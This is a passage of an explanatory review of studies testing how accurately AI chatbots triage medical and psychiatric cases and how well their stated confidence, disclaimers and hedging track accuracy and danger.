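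The physicians placed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face, at C. It appears to be the only case with a single correct level in the study's category for neurology and ear, nose and throat problems, where 22 of 32 responses recommended the emergency department. The study counts these as errors, but someone at home whose face has suddenly drooped can't easily tell Bell's palsy from a stroke, and most doctors would be glad to see that person go to hospital.

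The low score on minor cases is also less serious than it sounds. ChatGPT Health never sent any of these patients to the emergency department, and most of its errors were by one level, such as advising a routine appointment for someone who could have stayed at home. The errors were also much more common when the chatbot was given only symptoms, and suggesting a test to someone who hasn't had one is a fairly small mistake. For the patient with a sore throat, it recommended too much care in 13 of 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in none when the message included a negative test for streptococcal infection and a normal white cell count.

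OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a British publication for family doctors. The objection about updates applies to every test of a commercial chatbot and does not make the January results wrong. The objection about typical use is more serious, because an ordinary user would not forbid the chatbot to ask questions or demand a single letter as the answer. The reviewer had raised the same concern. The researchers replied that they had not tried other wordings, but argued that the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real users because the study's tidy, complete descriptions gave it favourable conditions.

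### How the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, tested how much of the result depended on the format. In an earlier version of their paper, which contained only one study, they attributed the failures to the format, "not model capability". The latest version has the more cautious wording "not only model capability" in its title, because a second study did not support the original conclusion.

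The first study tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new cases. The models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time under the restrictive format and 70.1% of the time when they received messages in a patient's style and answered freely. The difference was far larger for three models in a separate test of one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

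The letters in this first study run in the opposite order from those in the table above. A means emergency care and D means staying at home, so the stroke is an A and the tension headache a D. This makes the two papers' tables easy to misread when compared. It also means that the models were given a slightly different multiple-choice question from ChatGPT Health, as well as different cases.

The second study used the plain version of each of the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. The researchers also rewrote each vignette as a patient-style message that kept all the medical facts. A physician checked these messages and had eight replaced. The researchers then compared four formats on six models, running each format twice except the one with the original wording and a free answer, which they ran once. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each assigned every prose answer a level from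 A to D. Both were also among the six models tested, so they judged their own answers as well as those of the others.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original fixed format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

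When the models answered naturally, their accuracy across all 60 vignettes fell slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%, and under-triage on the emergencies tripled to about the rate in the original headline. When the same patient-style messages asked for a one-letter answer, the under-triage rate fell back to 21%. A small change in the requested answer format made the same models look either fairly safe or quite dangerous.

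The 50% figure sounds more alarming than the answers behind it were. Every answer that the judging models scored as under-triage received a C, rather than a B or an A. For the ketoacidosis patient described only by symptoms, a typical answer identified probable ketoacidosis and told him to check his glucose and ketones now, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. For the asthma patient described without measurements, the models recommended care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

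No level on the four-level scale fits this advice, because "today" is sooner than 24 to 48 hours but less urgent than leaving for the emergency department immediately. The researchers had also told the judging models to score the main recommendation and ignore any instructions about what to do if things changed or a reading was high. Even then, the judges could still disagree sharply. When six models gave prose answers to the original wording of the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, one judge counted one answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five.

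A keyword search found conditional advice in 60% of the free-text answers, and in 34 of the 48 answers about the four emergencies. Another search found that 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient at least one direct question. The original format does not let a chatbot wait for a reply, and a test that ends after one message cannot show what the model would recommend after the patient replied.

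Whether the ketoacidosis answer is a miss depends on what the patient does with it. If he follows it exactly, he should reach hospital quickly, because he will either get a high reading on his glucose meter, which people with type 1 diabetes usually have, or be unable to take one. But he might read "see someone today", feel well enough to wait for the evening clinic and never check his glucose. "Go to the emergency department now" makes this less likely, so the lower score is not purely an artefact of scoring.

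Answer format is a less convincing explanation for the asthma case. Given only the symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses in the original format and 2 of 12 when they answered the patient-style message with a letter. Neither judge found an emergency recommendation in the 12 free-text answers to that message. However, the physician who audited a sample of the answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who can still speak in full sentences, and considered same-day care appropriate. If the physician is right, much of the original headline result reflects a disagreement between doctors about one patient.

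The 52% and 17% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first covers all 16 variations of each emergency and the second covers only the plain version. On the plain versions, ChatGPT Health missed one emergency out of four, and its accuracy across all 60 was 80.0%, close to the other models' 81.8%. These results give little reason to think the product was much worse than the leading models available separately. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the researchers cannot tell whether a difference between formats comes from the advice or from how the judges scored it.

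### The effect of a reassuring remark

Half of the messages in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study included a remark that someone close to the user had told them not to worry. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted from its usual level in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it.

The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). An odds ratio compares the odds of a shift with and without the remark, and a value of 1 means no effect. The ratio is about 4.5 when calculated directly from the totals. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares each case with itself, to account for some cases being much easier to shift than others. The remark had a clear effect by either measure, but 11.7 can make the number of changed answers seem larger than it was.

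The direction of the shifts is also less clear than the study's abstract suggests. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which the abstract describes as most of them, and the 40 include the eight shifts without a remark. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. Among urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

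A relative's reassuring remark may affect some models much more than others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent all 16 variations of each of the two symptom-only emergencies to two other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all eight messages without the remark but only one of the eight with it, and for asthma in five of the eight without it and two of the eight with it. The ketoacidosis result is striking because the symptoms were identical and a relative's opinion should not change the advice, but it comes from one case with one response per variation. The counts also need checking against the published answers, because a neighbouring table mislabels option A in the original prompts as emergency care when it meant staying at home.

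Race, sex and obstacles such as cost had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's recommendations. The study was too small to rule out a difference by race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of the urgent and emergency cases with a Black patient and 14.3% of those with a white patient, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

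### Good ordering and misplaced thresholds

Psychiatric cases test something different, because a blood test or vital sign rarely settles how urgent they are. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* covers 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. Its scale differs slightly from the one above, with B meaning an assessment within a week. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes to the specifications of two psychiatrists, one of whom screened them all. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned them into messages from patients or relatives, usually more than 500 words long, and was instructed to include every fact that mattered for the decision.

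The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because all the chatbots were given the same 28 emergencies. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick made 14 of the 23 errors, and seven of the 15 chatbots made none.

Of the chatbots' 786 incorrect recommendations, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots chose the right level for 94.4% of emergencies but only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, and four of them got all 28 of those cases wrong. This is almost the reverse of ChatGPT Health's results, which were best in the middle of the urgency scale. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

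Despite their low accuracy, the chatbots were fairly good at recognising which patients were in more danger. Suppose four patients belong at levels A, B, C and D. A chatbot that assigns them B, C, D and D has put them in nearly the right order but is correct about only one. The study measured ordering with Kendall's tau, which shows how well two rankings agree, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Every chatbot scored between 0.785 and 0.867, while their accuracy ranged from about 42% to 72%. They were similarly good at ordering the cases and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels.

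These lines are the chatbots' referral thresholds. Most of the 15 chatbots had low thresholds and recommended urgent care even when the chance of danger was moderate. ChatGPT Health seems to have had a higher threshold for the emergency department. When the physicians accepted either C or D, it recommended the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the illnesses and prompts differ, but it suggests that a chatbot can miss emergencies even if it can distinguish sicker patients from less sick ones.

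The researchers also had the chatbots give one sentence of advice instead of choosing one of the four levels. The chatbots recommended emergency care in 96.2% of emergencies, so free text did not produce the drop that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found. Different scoring rules may explain the discrepancy. The judging model in the psychiatric study had to score each answer by its most urgent action, whereas the judges in the other study had to ignore conditional instructions. "See someone today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" could therefore count as a D in the psychiatric study and a C in the other.

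Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement about the correct answers. Microsoft paid 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed on its triage level 63.1% of the time. A clinician and a chatbot agreed almost as often, 58.2% of the time. However, only one of the 50 clinicians was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or unspecific. The chatbots' under-triage rate was 8.1%, rather than 5.5%, for the cases that at least three-quarters of the raters considered emergencies.

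The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the study through a grant programme, and two of the authors list it as an affiliation. The paper states that the institute had no role in the design or analysis. Two other authors work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and the lead author is a contractor there. Microsoft sells health chatbots, but all 15 in the study came from other companies. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the researchers promise to release the data on publication, but an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

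### OpenEvidence and newer models

OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, did better than ChatGPT Health on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* reports, at second hand, that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies in the original set of vignettes, with a rate of 25% when given symptoms alone and zero when given measurements. It evidently used the blood tests well, whereas they seemed to lead ChatGPT Health to rate the cases as less urgent. A member of the public who could report only symptoms would benefit less.

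The most recent test avoids several of the earlier problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. They used the ordinary websites and allowed free-text answers. Two respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot produced them, and a third settled some disagreements. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately.

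ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of these 50 questions (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). The physicians considered the recommended level of care acceptable for 84%, 72% and 62% respectively. The remaining answers fit neither group, perhaps because they did not recommend a clear level. The questions differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the lower rates don't prove that OpenAI's models have improved since January. But the questions cover a much wider range of emergencies than the two patients did, and the results show that the lettered format was not the only cause of the problem with breathing.

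Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later. The clinical advice was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had changed anything between the two rounds. The reason for a change in advice hardly matters to the person asking, who will probably ask only once and act on the answer.

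### Where the errors gather

The 23 psychiatric misses partly resemble the asthma case. They came from nine of the 28 emergency vignettes. Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten, drunk or slept for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Their explanations gave more weight to the absence of a suicide plan or psychosis than to these dangers. Five chatbots missed the emergency in a person with advanced dementia who had become acutely confused and was refusing food, drink and essential medicine. One explanation mentioned that there was no stroke or chest pain.

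In each of these cases, the chatbots described the danger and then discounted it because a better-known warning sign was missing. They did the same with the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences. A missing sign can be good evidence that a particular disaster has not happened yet, but it is much weaker evidence of how a patient who has been getting worse for hours or days will be tomorrow.

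Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to choose the middle of the scale because very mild and very serious cases are rare in their training data. This would explain the main table, but it fits poorly with the perfect results on strokes and meningitis, and with the psychiatric chatbots, which did worst on cases in the middle. Their other explanation, that ChatGPT Health judges the patient's present state and neglects how the illness is developing, fits the misses better. It remains a hypothesis because none of these studies kept a case the same and varied only how fast the patient was getting worse.

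Descriptions with too little detail are the other common cause of errors. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test of patient-style messages with free-text answers, accuracy was 84.7% when the messages included measurements and 72.6% when they contained only symptoms. The two judges together recorded under-triage 103 times in the symptom-only cases and 34 times in the others. Models can still make mistakes when they have measurements, as the ketoacidosis results from ChatGPT Health show, because they can overlook abnormal numbers when a few others are normal.

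The under-triaged emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study, its replication on the same vignettes and the psychiatric study all received a C, so none of the chatbots told these patients to stay at home or wait a week. A day's delay could still kill someone with severe asthma, but this is a narrower failure than being unable to tell an emergency from a minor complaint. A person who types that their arm is weak and their speech is slurred will very probably get the right advice, but someone who leaves out the detail that reveals the danger, as in Andrew Bean's example, may not.

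## Whether stated confidence changes with accuracy and danger

Chatbots nearly always tell someone with textbook stroke symptoms to go to hospital, but they may sound as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Researchers test this by measuring confidence in several ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Suppose a model has to choose a level of care from A to D for someone with a headache, and it picks C. Researchers can read its confidence from:

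- the number or word it gives when they ask how sure it is
- the probability it assigned to the token "C" just before printing it
- how often it picks C when they ask the same question many times
- hedging in its prose, such as "this could be" or "I'm not a doctor"

The only sign of confidence a chatbot user normally sees is the hedging in the answer. Users can ask for a numerical confidence rating, but the model generates that number one token at a time, like the rest of its reply, so it may reflect how people tend to write about certainty more than how reliable the answer is.

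Token probability comes directly from the model's calculations, but outsiders can't always get it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) excluded Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide the probabilities at the time. The measure also works best when the whole answer is a single letter. "See a doctor today" and "get this looked at this afternoon" give the same advice in different tokens, so no single token probability measures confidence in that advice. And if a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may reach an answer, such as option C, well before it prints the letter, in which case the probability of "C" will be close to 100% whether or not C is right.

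Confidence can be estimated from how often a model's repeated answers agree, without access to its internals. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the wording without changing the medical problem. But a model can make the same mistake every time. In 15 of 16 responses, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient described only by symptoms. Measured by agreement, its confidence in that wrong answer would be about 94%, nearly as high as its 100% for the stroke.

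### Calibration error and the Brier score

To check calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

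The Brier score uses individual answers instead of groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

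The table compares three imaginary models that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Confidence the model reports | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 90 of 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100% for 80 answers, 50% for 20 | 80 of 80 and 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Always 100% | 90 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The model that always reports 90% has a calibration error of zero, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. But nobody could tell from its stated confidence which ten answers are wrong. The model that reports either 100% or 50% is just as accurate and well calibrated, but all its mistakes are among the 20 answers it marks as 50%, so a reader would know which ones to check. So even if a chatbot has a low calibration error, someone asking it about a headache may not be able to tell from its stated confidence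 whether to doubt the answer.

### Confidence in the triage studies

In reply to a reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study, Ramaswamy and colleagues analysed whether the chatbot's stated confidence was related to its mistakes. Its average confidence was 79.3% when it recommended the right level of care and 76.1% when it recommended the wrong one. The standard deviations were 8.5 and 8.0 points, so the two distributions overlap heavily. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the AUROC for using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones is only about 0.61.

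The researchers then compared right and wrong responses to the same vignette and found no significant link between confidence and accuracy, though the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 0.78 for every 10 points of confidence, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.54). They concluded that the overall difference in confidence came from some vignettes being harder than others, and that the model's confidence is not an informative signal of accuracy.

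This conclusion goes slightly too far. A person with a single set of symptoms would want to know whether theirs is a hard case, and a warning of that kind would show up as a difference in confidence between vignettes. ChatGPT Health's confidence seemed slightly lower on harder cases, but the three-point gap is far too small for anyone to act on.

The psychiatric study used a cruder confidence scale of low, medium, high or unknown. According to *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots chose the right triage level only 53% of the time. Only about 73 ratings were not high, so the chatbots must have reported high confidence in at least 700 of their 786 mistakes.

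The ratings can't have closely followed the difficulty of the cases either. The chatbots mostly gave wrong answers on the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Even if all the lower ratings went to those cases, at least four in five of the ratings for them were high.

The prompt did not define high confidence, so a chatbot may have been rating how sure it was that the person needed help soon, rather than how sure it was of choosing C over B, where clinicians often disagreed too. Nearly all the mistakes were too urgent by a single level, which fits this more charitable reading. That reading doesn't excuse the high ratings for the 23 missed emergencies, where the chatbots recommended waiting up to two days.

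### Confidence on exam questions

Calibration is easier to measure on exam questions than on triage cases because exam questions more often have undisputed answers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a collection of Indian medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.

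| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The paper appeared in June 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them. Calibration error also varied by subject, averaging 0.041 across the models for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident.

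GPT-5 could have improved on its calibration error of about 0.06 without assessing its own answers at all. Its accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so if it had reported 91% confidence for every answer, its error would have been around 0.03. Boie and colleagues interpret an error of 0.10 as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten. This is true of a model that always reports 100%, but a model that reports 80% and is right 90% of the time has the same error because it is too cautious.

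Bentegeac and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The nine models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Phi and Gemma. The models' typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, barely better than chance, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87.

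GPT-4o was right 89% of the time overall. The researchers found the best cut-off between high and low confidence for both its stated confidence and its token probability. Answers with low stated confidence were still right 79% of the time, while those with low token probability were right only 66% of the time. Token probability, which the model calculates as it generates an answer, was therefore a better warning of error. The model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, the same as if it had reported 89% for every answer (0.89 × 0.11 is about 0.10).

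Kim and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2024 on 100 questions with misleading cues. In one question, a patient's blood thinners suggest a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain, so a bleed is impossible. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. When the researchers measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed, even the best models were overconfident.

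Repeating the questions did not reliably expose the mistakes. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts and eight incorrectly in at least 11 of 15. The other three had more mixed results. These questions are much stranger than most messages from patients, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would be overconfident in ordinary use.

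### Confidence when explaining scans

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, used questions closer to what patients ask. They used 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital to create 2,000 questions in the style of a patient, and collected 12,000 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a July 2025 version of Grok. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of them, agreeing with its grades about 90% of the time.

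The models' confidence ratings hardly varied. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers, while GPT-4o mini chose 9 for 84.0% and Claude chose 9 for 70.9%. Accuracy varied more, from 98.1% on the meaning of medical terms to 82.3% on questions about diagnostic confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

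Gemini marked 146 answers as containing a clinically significant error, and the models had given 129 of them a confidence of at least 8. These included all 7 of Grok's marked answers, 106 of GPT-4o mini's 113 and 16 of Claude's 26. The study's abstract gives the number of errors as 131, but the counts for the three models add up to 146.

Claude's result is better than the low correlation suggests. It rated its confidence below 8 for 10 of its 26 serious errors, but the study's error rates imply that it gave such low ratings to only about 3% of all its answers. A low rating was therefore a useful warning, although most of the serious errors did not have one. Patients would have seen the rating only if they had asked for it.

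### Larger and newer models

Larger models tend to be better calibrated. Boie and colleagues found this within the GPT-5 family, and GPT-5's error was half that of the older GPT-4o. Bentegeac and colleagues found the same general pattern among earlier models, as did Kim and colleagues. GPT-5 was even slightly underconfident in an experiment that removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions (see the next section).

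Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone and doesn't require a model to get better at recognising its mistakes. A model that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.35 if it gets 60% of questions right, but only 0.05 if it gets 90% right.

But higher accuracy does not fully explain better calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 despite being slightly less accurate. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for GPT-4o, so OpenAI's later models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even in 2024, then, some models' stated confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was wrong.

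It is unclear how far these gains carry over to triage. The psychiatric study included newer models than Boie and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and almost all the confidence ratings were still high. The scale may be partly responsible, because a model that was 85% sure of one answer and 99% sure of another might reasonably call both high. The tasks also differ, since an exam question usually includes everything needed to find its one correct answer, whereas the boundary between two triage levels is often a matter of judgement. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask current models for their confidence as a percentage on both kinds of question.

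### Disclaimers and hedging

A person who never asks a chatbot for a numerical confidence rating has to judge its confidence from its wording. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched for one kind of caution, an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 they asked 17 models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common health questions, three times each.

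The share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The mix of companies changed from year to year, which affects the averages, but the decline is also clear within OpenAI's models. GPT-4 included disclaimers in 16.5% of answers and GPT-4.5 in none. The rates also differed by subject:

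| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Medication safety | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Disclaimers were thus about a third as common for emergencies as for ordinary symptoms, so the models did not reserve them for dangerous questions. But the figures do not measure whether the models told people to seek care, because the researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. An answer that said only "call an ambulance now" would have no disclaimer and could be exactly right.

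The pattern was the opposite for medical images, where models were more likely to include a disclaimer with high-risk images, such as malignant skin lesions or suspicious mammograms, than with low-risk ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo included one with 34% of mammograms overall but 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Caution can therefore vary with danger, at least in some older models. Among the models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers with images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them only with 3.1% of skin images. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included them with 26.0% to 68.8% of images, depending on the type.

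Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. The adaptation matters most, because a fixed notice, such as the website's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, is the same for everyone.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes another test, published in *BMJ Open*, in which researchers put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025. The chatbots consistently answered with confidence and few caveats, although the researchers judged half of the answers problematic. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

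The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and chose subjects where it is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, so half is probably too high for everyday questions. The models are also old by now, and one was already old at the time. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists ChatGPT 3.5, a version from November 2022, alongside Grok 2 from August 2024 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama from December 2024. More refusals would not have been the best outcome, since a chatbot can usually correct a false claim about vaccines without refusing to discuss them. The lack of caveats is more relevant, because caveats could have shown readers which claims had weak evidence behind them.

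### Whether readers notice

Uniform wording would matter less if people could spot a bad answer. The reviewer who asked Ramaswamy and colleagues about confidence also pointed them to an experiment in *NEJM AI*. According to the reviewer, it found that patients were equally likely to pursue a language model's medical advice regardless of its quality.

Experts can miss errors too. Three radiologists who independently checked answers in Shin and colleagues' study each missed an average of 12.4% of the deficiencies that a panel later agreed on. The researchers attributed one of these oversights to the answer's professional tone but did not test that explanation. Before reaching agreement, the panel also read Gemini's reasons for the marks it gave, which may have influenced its members.

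Explicit doubt seems to change how people use an answer. Boie and colleagues cite *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a 2024 experiment in which expressions of uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a language model. This supports having chatbots hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. But if a chatbot hedged about what to do as well as about the cause of the symptoms, people might be less willing to follow good advice, such as to call an ambulance.

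### Danger at equal difficulty

None of the studies described here varies danger while keeping difficulty the same. In the psychiatric study, the emergencies were also the easiest cases for the chatbots. Sharma and colleagues compared emergency questions with questions about symptoms, but did not match the two sets for how often models answer correctly. They also did not match their high-risk and low-risk images for difficulty, and a malignant lesion may be easier or harder to interpret than a benign one.

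The strict claim that chatbots are equally confident regardless of severity therefore remains untested. The psychiatric ratings come closest to supporting it, because almost all were high at every level of urgency, but the scale was too coarse to show smaller differences.

A direct test would need four groups of cases: easy and safe, easy and dangerous, hard and safe, and hard and dangerous. Researchers could run each case many times to measure a model's accuracy, then match the groups so that the model was right on, say, 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones, whether or not they were dangerous. They would ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and record its hedging about the cause separately from its hedging about what to do.

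A good chatbot would express less confidence on hard cases than on easy ones, and about the same confidence on safe and dangerous cases of equal difficulty. If its confidence didn't fall on hard cases, the complaint about uniform confidence would be justified. If its confidence fell on dangerous cases that it assessed as accurately as safe ones, people having a stroke could receive more tentative advice than people with a tension headache.

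## Whether models notice that a message is not enough

Most of the confidence tests above gave the model a complete case. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache mentions only what seems important to them, and a model that is well calibrated on complete cases might answer as confidently as if nothing were missing.

Asking the patient questions or examining them can supply missing facts about the case, such as how quickly the pain came on, but not medical knowledge that the model lacks.

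*MediQ*, a 2024 benchmark, initially gives the model only some of a patient's details. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used its cases to test one open model, Qwen3-30B, without letting it ask questions. On three sets of questions, the model answered 69%, 60% and 58% correctly with partial details, and 91%, 88% and 86% with all of them. Its medical knowledge was the same both times, so the missing facts account for the difference of 22 to 28 percentage points. With all the details, the model still got 9% to 14% of questions wrong, and more facts about the patient would not have fixed those errors. The model was right more than half the time with only partial details, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it had enough information.

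### Warnings that details may be missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested how five models respond to warnings about missing information. They sent each model 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, once unchanged and three times with different notes added. In the mildest note, they told the model that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the strongest, they told it that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if it was unsure. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's stated confidence was above 80%.

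The table shows the results without a note and with the strongest one.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
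| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

In this experiment, none of the notes changed accuracy by more than 2.4 points, and the strongest note slightly reduced confident errors in all five models. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls and confident errors rise substantially as uncertainty increases, but that fits only the paper's other experiment, described below.

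The notes were false alarms, because the researchers had removed nothing from the questions, yet they treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to take in uncertainty. GPT-5 was right about 83% of the time with or without the note, so its confidence of about 80% was already slightly too low, and lowering it would have made its calibration worse. This is the slight underconfidence mentioned in the previous section, and it was measured with the right option still available. The other four models were overconfident throughout and should have reported less confidence even without a note. The experiment shows how models respond to a caution in the prompt, but not whether they would notice a real gap in a case.

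### Removing the right answer

In their other experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they placed at a random position in the list. They counted a model as abstaining correctly if it chose this option.

| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Average confidence | Confident errors, share of all answers |
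|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
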